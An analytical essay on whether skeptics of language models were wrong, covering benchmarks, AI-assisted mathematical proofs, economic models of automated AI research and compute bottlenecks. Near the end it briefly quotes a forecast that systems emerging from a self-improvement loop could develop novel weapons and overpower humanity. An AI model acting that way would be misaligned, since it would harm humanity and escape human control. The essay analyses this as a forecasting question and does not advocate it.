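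Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if they acted. In his view they also lack a real goal, so no result of their actions counts as success or failure, and they have nothing to learn from. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, predicts that systems that learn mostly from their own experience will overtake those that learn mostly from human writing.

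Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has a more favorable view of language models. He thinks imitating human text gives them a useful start, somewhat as evolution does for animals. But in an October 2025 interview with Patel he put AGI about a decade away, partly because models can't retain what someone tells them. He also considers reinforcement learning a crude way to train models. If a model reaches the right answer after hundreds of steps, training reinforces all of them, including the mistakes, whereas a person would work out which steps had helped.

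Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) draws on his attempts to use language models for his podcast. They were passable at rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, but they didn't improve with practice. He thought human employees are valuable mainly because they learn from their failures and gradually learn what the job needs. A model starts each session from the same place, and its user can only write better instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending him away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

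### Tests built to expose the gaps

Chollet's argument is the easiest to test because he built a benchmark for it, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a colored grid being transformed, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, and by 2026 the best models scored about 98%.

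In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a much harder test of the ability that language models were supposed to lack. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with humans. People can solve every game, but the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly, to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

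GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day it scored 99.9% on another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and a long game produces more than that, so the system has to keep some of the text, summarize some and discard the rest. Better context management apparently raised the score by 37 percentage points.

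This gap is strong evidence against the claim that scaffolding can't supply what is missing, since ordinary software made up nearly all of the shortfall seen with the Standard harness. But Chollet's definition gives a system less credit for skill that its designers built in, so it matters whether the extra software was general note-keeping or contained some knowledge of what such games require. Patel's complaint also still stands, because keeping track of one game is much easier than remembering for months what a particular employer wants. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

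Another demanding test, FrontierMath Tier 4, is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in between. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers to faulty problems, but that could hardly explain so large a rise.

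### The proofs of autumn 2026

Unlike benchmark problems, open problems have no answer key that could leak into the training data. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the breakthrough to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October it released 706 results at once. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

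The Riemann proof has had by far the most thorough checking. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify that each step follows from the ones before. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned, in a report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, that the main danger with Lean is proving something slightly different from what one meant to prove. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library therefore isolated the library's statement of the hypothesis and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. They reported in a joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several proof checkers had accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

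Individual mathematicians also repeated the work. Andrew Sutherland at MIT checked all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His checks covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures sometimes given the same name. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

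The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, more because of its prize rules than any doubt about the proof. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof historically significant but said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

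OpenAI's September result has weaker support. It is a purported proof that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. No one had independently verified it at that point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. But two and a half months later, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026), mathematicians were still saying that the proof looked right but that nobody had fully checked it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster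 of New York University have since announced a stronger result on the same problem. The Riemann proof would be safer evidence for an argument about AI's abilities.

The AI's share of the credit for that proof is harder to settle. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it toward promising approaches, though he says that it far outpaced him near the end and that he hasn't mastered all of the mathematics. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released his own incomplete proof, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, found it credible and without major gaps. So it would be wrong to say that the problem was beyond unaided people, but Claude plainly did work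 that almost no mathematician could have done.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Understanding AI notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao was not skeptical of AI mathematics in general, and had predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile.

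### What the skeptics can reply

One reply is that mathematics is unusually well suited to training with automatic grading. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, a company can have its models attempt a huge number of problems, keep the solutions that pass and train the next model on them, so no human has to supply the data. But no program can check whether a model has chosen the right candidate for a job or given a patient good advice.

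Sutton made a version of this point before the recent proofs. When Patel raised AI's success in mathematics, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of given assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves, which takes experience of it. Yet *Welcome to the Era of Experience* used mathematics as an example of learning from experience. It described how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. If the newest models learned in a similar way, their success supports Sutton's claim that experience beats imitation, but it also undermines his dismissal of language models, since they turned out to be a good starting point for learning from experience.

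Another objection is that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. The Riemann proof could supply such evidence, since Tao said in March that a proof would almost certainly need either new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Nobody knows yet which of these, if either, Claude's proof contains. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, mostly combined familiar ideas, but that Claude's proof seems to use "completely different ingredients". Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, says mathematicians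 know it is correct but don't know what it is. According to thezvi, Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, so they may find out sooner than they feared.

Skeptics also say that their claim never depended on the benchmark. That is fair to Chollet. When o3 passed his first ARC test, he wrote that passing it didn't amount to AGI and that he would recognize AGI when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard the question is still open, and a fourth ARC test that models fail would count in his favor. But the reply gets weaker each time someone uses it, because a skeptic who cites a low score as evidence that an ability is missing has to accept a high score on the same test as at least some evidence that it is present.

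Much of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means. In 2022 it mostly meant training a larger network on more text, and Chollet argued that no amount of extra computing power would have taken GPT-4 to o3's score. Companies later scaled reinforcement learning, the time models spend reasoning before they answer, and the number of agents working together. Skeptics can say with some justification that these were new ideas and that the old method had reached its limits. But this point is of little use for forecasting AI, because the new ideas took only a few years to arrive and the resulting systems are still built around language models.

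### Which predictions have failed

LeCun's predictions about particular facts did badly. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because no text explains this. Language models were answering such questions within about a year. His argument from compounding errors has also failed as a prediction about long tasks. OpenAI's agents generated roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the Navier–Stokes problem alone, and if errors could only accumulate, the output could not have been coherent. The formula assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back to fix it, but current models often do, and a proof checker catches many of the mistakes they miss.

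The claim that language models can only repeat what they have read has also proved false. Patel once asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that knew so much about so many fields had never connected two facts to make a discovery. The question was a good one then, but Patel now considers it resolved because of the mathematical results.

Marcus's record is more mixed. Deep learning did not hit a wall in 2022, if hitting a wall means that capabilities stop improving. Yet the Riemann proof came from a neural network working with a symbolic checker, which is close to the hybrid he has recommended for decades. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a computer-checkable form, and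 another is to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours. AI could well do both by then. Others are to write Pulitzer-caliber books and an Oscar-caliber screenplay, but thezvi still calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

Several important predictions have had no proper test. LeCun predicts that a machine with a learned world model will surpass language models at understanding and acting in the physical world, and results on proofs and small video games provide little evidence either way. Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs to 2035, and Patel's dates for taxes and on-the-job learning are 2028 and 2032. Marcus's complaint about reliability is hard to judge from successes of this kind. A checker discards failed proofs, so a model can make any number of bad attempts before producing a good one, whereas an accountant's bad attempts reach the client. Error rates on realistic work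 would therefore test his view much better than the hardest problem a model has solved.

### Why Patel changed his mind

According to a summary of a 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel forecast a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. His 2030 date for superintelligence is therefore a large change, but he hasn't withdrawn his account of what models lack. In his answers to critics, he says that models are still worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't be his video editor.

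He used to think AI had to be able to learn on the job before it could do much valuable work. Now he thinks it can automate AI research without learning on the job, because he sees that research as similar to mathematics. The speed of progress in mathematics persuaded him that models can go from poor to superhuman in such a field within about three years. He answers Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem without the ability to ask deep questions, so it may not need that ability to improve AI either. The improved systems would then acquire it.

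*An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* agrees that AI can help to improve AI without long-term memory, because the researchers using it have their own, but concludes that nobody knows how far or how fast the process would go. According to Transformer, AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from as little data as people do. Automated researchers should be very good at finding one if that means trying thousands of variations and measuring which works best. But if it requires the kind of question that Ord says AI can't yet ask, they could use a great deal of computing power improving the wrong design.

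### A fast takeoff without language models

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, is very skeptical of language models but still expects superintelligence to arrive abruptly. He thinks the models' abilities come largely from imitation. Training a model on a sentence makes it more likely to write that sentence in the same context, whereas a person who hears a strange remark tries to make sense of it and may reject it. Humans, 8 billion copies of basically one brain design, built science and industry with no earlier civilization to imitate. Byrnes infers that the brain contains a fairly simple method for figuring things out, which language models lack and researchers will eventually discover.

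He expects that getting from the first impressive version of such an AI to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps between zero and 30 person-years. A crude version would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so few people would pay attention to it. By the time it did something remarkable, its developers would have solved most of the problem. They would also not need to adapt the AI to each occupation, because it could learn an unfamiliar job on its own, as people do.

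The claim that partial versions would be useless is the weak point. Evolution built the brain through many small changes, which suggests that many of its parts are useful separately. Developers would try to combine any useful part with existing language models long before they had the whole. The first versions might also need far more computing power than a brain does, in which case they would improve over years as the algorithms became more efficient. Byrnes answers that the important part is the cortex's way of learning, and that the brain's other tricks are either irrelevant to language models or already known to their developers. If he is right, even a complete stall in language models would be little evidence of how much time is left before superintelligence.

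## Whether automated AI research runs into diminishing returns

Even if AI becomes able to do everything human AI researchers do, progress may not accelerate sharply. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this doesn't follow. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the machines might have to do more and more research just to keep progress at its old pace.

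### The loop as an equation

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability, so that $A$ doubles when half the computing power will do. Let $R$ be the amount of research effort. In suitable units, the growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{-\beta}\,R^{\lambda}$$

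where $\dot A$ is the increase in $A$ per unit of time. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the same team makes progress half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is twice as good. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well extra effort pays. If it is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. It is lower if the extra researchers duplicate each other's work.

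As long as people do the research, $R$ depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. In the simplest case $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth now accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller.

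Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling of the software takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If $\lambda$ is 1.2, the next two doublings take about 10.4 and 9.1 months. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, they take about 14.8 and 18.2 months.

This kind of acceleration is slower than the word "explosion" suggests. Even with $\lambda$ at 1.2, the first three doublings take more than two and a half years. The doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so the formula gives infinitely good software in less than eight years. The formula must therefore stop being accurate before then. A fast takeoff needs a much bigger gap between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, or a much shorter first doubling.

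Even with diminishing returns, progress can speed up greatly for a time. Suppose that replacing human researchers with AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, progress becomes about five times as fast, and software efficiency doubles nearly four times in the first year instead of once. The pace then declines, but it doesn't fall back to its old level until the software is about 200 times as efficient as at the start. So a skeptic who showed that $\lambda$ is below $\beta$ would rule out a self-sustaining explosion, but not a few years of much faster progress.

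In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord adds the generation time, which the smooth equation leaves out. This is how long it takes to go once around the loop, since a company has to train and test a better model before the model can help with the next one. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential. A number that squares itself every month goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, yet it is finite on every date. Ord's result is therefore a good argument against a literal singularity and a weaker one against a fast takeoff, which only requires several years of progress to happen in one. It also points to a practical limit, because a training run that lasts months can't be part of a loop that repeats every week.

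### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from outside AI. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* summarizes a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but the research effort behind this has grown nearly 20-fold since 1971. Research effort on corn and soybeans grew at least 6-fold, and by a narrower measure more than 20-fold, yet their yields grew no faster. Cotton and wheat are partial exceptions, because their yields grew steadily for long periods with constant research effort.

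These findings, which skeptics often cite, show only that $\beta$ is above zero. The loop's outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$. When a technology grows at a steady rate, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. In roughly four decades of steady progress, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so the ratio for chips is nearly 5. Ideas about chips were getting much harder to find throughout this period, but a ratio that high would still have been enough for a sharp acceleration if chips had designed their own successors and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research. There was no such loop because denser chips did not do research.

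The case for an explosion in AI relies on similar calculations for software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether AI that could run the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the new system, would start a runaway feedback loop. Their colleagues Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. In these fields, doubling research effort has generally more than doubled efficiency, which puts $\lambda/\beta$ above 1.

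That is evidence for the loop, but it isn't strong. The data cover only ten years for computer vision and four for reinforcement learning, and all the estimates have serious flaws, according to the survey they come from. Both fields are also much narrower than training a general model. Davidson has nevertheless suggested that capabilities might rise a thousandfold in a single year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If he means software efficiency, that is ten doublings, or about six years of progress at the recent rate of tripling every year.

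The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They conclude from their model of how AI speeds up AI research that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

How sharply returns to compute appear to diminish depends on how progress is measured. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whatever the starting level. The compute needed for each extra point therefore grows exponentially, even if new ideas are no harder to find. Returns look better when progress is measured in task length. Five points correspond to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so doubling the length of tasks that models can complete has required a little more than twice the compute.

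Ord also points out that, under the classic scaling law, a model's prediction loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) is inversely proportional to computing power raised to a power of about 0.05, so halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computing power. Companies have accepted this because small reductions in loss have brought large gains in ability. But computing power costs money, and if spending stops growing, better software will have to supply all of the progress that extra chips now provide.

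### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labor, chips or other outside inputs. They estimate how much a given increase in research effort improves software, how much that improvement raises the model's score on the Epoch index, and how much each extra point adds to research effort. They use the last two estimates instead of assuming that research effort rises in proportion to software.

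They take both research effort and algorithmic efficiency (the $A$ of the equation) to have been tripling every year, so in the long run doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, because the next doubling of efficiency will require twice the effort. That is about 15% more research effort per point, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

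| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Tripling every year | A 2024 estimate from model-training data |
| Growth of research effort | Tripling every year | Estimates of staff and chip growth, with an assumption about how much each counts |
| Index points per doubling of efficiency | About 4.5 | Measurements of training compute, with an assumption that better algorithms have the same effect |
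| Extra research effort per index point | Unknown; needs to exceed 15% | A rough guess from employees' reports |

The missing number, the research speedup per point, appears to be below 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, because employees tend to overestimate their uplift and because research needs more than labor. Greenblatt's rough formula implies that a fourfold labor uplift makes research only about 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% per point.

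A loop that fails this test can still matter a great deal. At 9% per point, each improvement in software leads to a further improvement a little more than half as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

$$1 + 0.56 + 0.56^2 + \dots \approx 2.3$$

so if the outside inputs keep growing as before, software progress could eventually become more than twice as fast and then stay at the new rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

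The result is also sensitive to the first row of the table. According to a 2026 estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of development are counted, not only those in the initial training on text. If that is right and research effort still only triples each year, each doubling of effort produces about two doublings of efficiency. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the 9% from employees' reports. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would raise the threshold again.

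In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. This seems right. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter, and nobody has measured the most important one.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites the same model but estimates a much larger shortfall, with the loop needing to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the rest of the calibration stays the same, his estimate implies that each index point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. AI would then have raised research effort by about 30–60% over those 16 points, compared with the 300% implied by the employees' reports.

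Naam puts more weight on OpenAI's data about what its researchers do than on people's impressions of how fast they work. Token use per OpenAI researcher grew 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Naam adds that Anthropic says more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace. If so, part of AI's help offsets the growing difficulty of the research.

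The number of experiments is better documented than self-reported uplift, but it isn't the same as research output. Researchers who run 1.6 times as many experiments may learn much more than 1.6 times as much if AI also helps them choose better ones. The number also depends on how many chips are available, however good the AI is. A feedback loop as weak as Naam estimates, in what he calls a tentative estimate, would eventually make progress only about 11–25% faster. That fits badly with the later estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, unless most of the acceleration has another cause. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions one cause proposed by critics, that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

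### Whether a million copies help

Automated research is appealing largely because it could greatly increase the number of researchers. Davidson told Transformer that the biggest innovations in AI may come from only a few dozen top people. A company with an AI as good as they are could run thousands or millions of copies. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling effective research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, so $\lambda$ is about 1.4.

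In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam points out that these figures are assumptions. He argues that experiments with groups of agents show much smaller gains on hard problems. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger groups suggests that returns are logarithmic or worse, meaning each doubling of the number of agents adds the same fixed amount or less.

If output is proportional to the number of researchers, ten doublings of that number raise output about 1,000-fold, or about 14,000-fold with Chan and colleagues' figure. With logarithmic returns, and a first doubling that doubles output, it rises 11-fold. In the growth equation, logarithmic returns make $\lambda$ shrink as the group gets larger. For a million agents it would be about 0.07, far too low for a self-sustaining loop unless ideas hardly get harder to find.

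The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects a similar problem. He predicts in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to AI development, but that adding agents and computing power will bring more loss and repetition. This is plausible for copies of one model, which are likely to have the same ideas and miss the same things. Ten thousand agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but nobody outside the company knows whether a thousand would have been enough.

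How far these experiments apply to AI research depends on how AI improves. Naam accepts that many agents can solve many separate problems faster. If AI improves mainly through thousands of small, fairly independent changes, a company can give each agent a different one, and returns might stay close to proportional for a long time. Naam expects progress to depend on a few conceptual breakthroughs instead, in which case most of the copies would be redundant. His argument also applies best to copies of today's models. The loop is supposed to improve the model as well as run more copies of it, and a group of better models may succeed where a larger group of the old ones would not.

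### Running short of experiments

Automating researchers doesn't by itself provide more compute for experiments. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company changes the ratio of labor to compute when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is low, a company with plenty of researchers and too few chips gains little by adding more researchers.

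With labor $L$, experiment compute $E$, equal weights and an elasticity of $\sigma$, a standard formula for research output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{L}+\dfrac{1}{E}}$$

Suppose a company starts with one unit of labor and one unit of compute, which together produce one unit of output. If its compute stays the same but its labor becomes unlimited, $1/L$ falls to zero and output rises to 2. Patel expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. With this elasticity, 50 times the labor would not quite double the company's output.

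A somewhat higher elasticity gives a very different answer:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |

Greenblatt's formula corresponds to the last row, with slightly unequal weights, so it assumes no fixed ceiling. With ten times the labor, elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give fairly similar results, which could easily be indistinguishable in noisy data. With unlimited labor, an elasticity of 0.8 could produce a strong boost and an elasticity of 1 an explosion. Past experience may therefore be a poor guide to this bottleneck, because AI companies have never had anything close to unlimited labor.

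Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute from how their use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek varied with their relative price from 2014 to 2024. Labor seems able to replace compute easily in the version of their model that treats all research compute alike, but hardly at all in the version based on how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest current models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

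The two versions differ because it is uncertain how large an experiment must be to be informative. Better software would ease the bottleneck by letting a company run more experiments of a given size on the same chips. But if only experiments near the size of the next model are informative, and that model keeps getting larger, the bottleneck remains. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe how widely experts disagree about such obstacles. A company could learn more by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labor and compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

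Training compute may also limit progress. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements had raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new ideas help only at large scale, automated researchers could find plenty of them and still have to wait for larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because their computers were getting larger. With a fixed number of chips, they would have had a reason to look for different ideas.

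Compute won't stay fixed, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them. AI progress can therefore also speed itself up through the economy, but more slowly, since data centers take time to build and communities can refuse them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the company redacted the analysis.

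### Why a weak loop might get stronger

An estimate of the loop's average strength over a year or more could be badly out of date by the end of that period. If all of the fourfold uplift at Anthropic came from the last nine of the 16 index points, the recent gain was about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

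The loop can be expected to strengthen as AI does more of the research, because a better model improves only the part that AI does, whether that is 5% or most of it. The economists express this by multiplying AI's share of research spending by the value of one extra index point, measured in additional AI researchers of the old quality. An estimate from 2023 implies that a point is worth roughly 15–30% more AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would therefore have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers.

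By that calculation, the loop might fall short even under full automation, particularly since experiments would still take part of the budget. But the value of a point comes from combining two old studies of different tasks and models. If the threshold is lower, nearer 7%, a company would have to spend only about a quarter to a half of its budget in this way. Outsiders can't tell how close any company is, because none has published the figure.

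A feedback loop in AI research can strengthen for a time and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Some components also have hard limits. A program that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve whatever has become the bottleneck.

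Patel partly answers this with his comparison to mathematics. He argues that AI research offers many easy discoveries that can be made with persistence and a talent for connecting ideas, and that AI already has both. He also sponsored a study of the initial training on text, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The main improvements were better ways to filter text and produce synthetic data. As Patel says, machine learning researchers do this work without needing experts in other fields.

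Skeptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same finding. If most algorithmic progress is progress in data, then AI that invents new algorithms might soon have no suitable data to use them on. The better reading depends on the kind of data. Filtering probably provides a one-time gain, since a developer can throw out the bad text only once. There is no obvious limit to making new reinforcement learning problems, and Patel expects automated engineers to produce tens of thousands of times as many training environments as exist now. If models can learn something useful from most of these environments, a shortage of data will not stop the loop for a long time, but the extra environments will add very little if most are variations on what the models can already do.

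## Whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon excel in every field

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would by definition excel at AI research, but possibly at little else. To become top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), it would also have to outdo the best lawyers, salespeople and drug developers at their own work. Lifland and colleagues think this could take only months, since they expect a SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Much of the alarm about a fast takeoff depends on this step. Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones, expects the systems that come out of the feedback loop to develop novel weapons very quickly and to overpower humanity easily in a conflict.

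For modeling, the AI Futures Project defines TED-AI more precisely. If the system were dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all of them at once. So the system doesn't need to know every job in advance, but three months is a short time to learn a job whose results take years to appear.

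The group's forecasting model has no separate stage for learning those jobs. The modelers measure progress beyond SAR by further gains in research skill, and they guess how large those gains must be before the system also dominates other fields. They call this translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". They also assume that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland's own forecast is for a later date than the model's, partly because data might be scarcer than that, but he made this adjustment by judgment, outside the model's equations.

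METR's report on Anthropic covers only how much AI helps with AI research, so it can't settle whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon excel in every field. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out that people who expect superintelligence later usually dispute this step. He finds a bottleneck there plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

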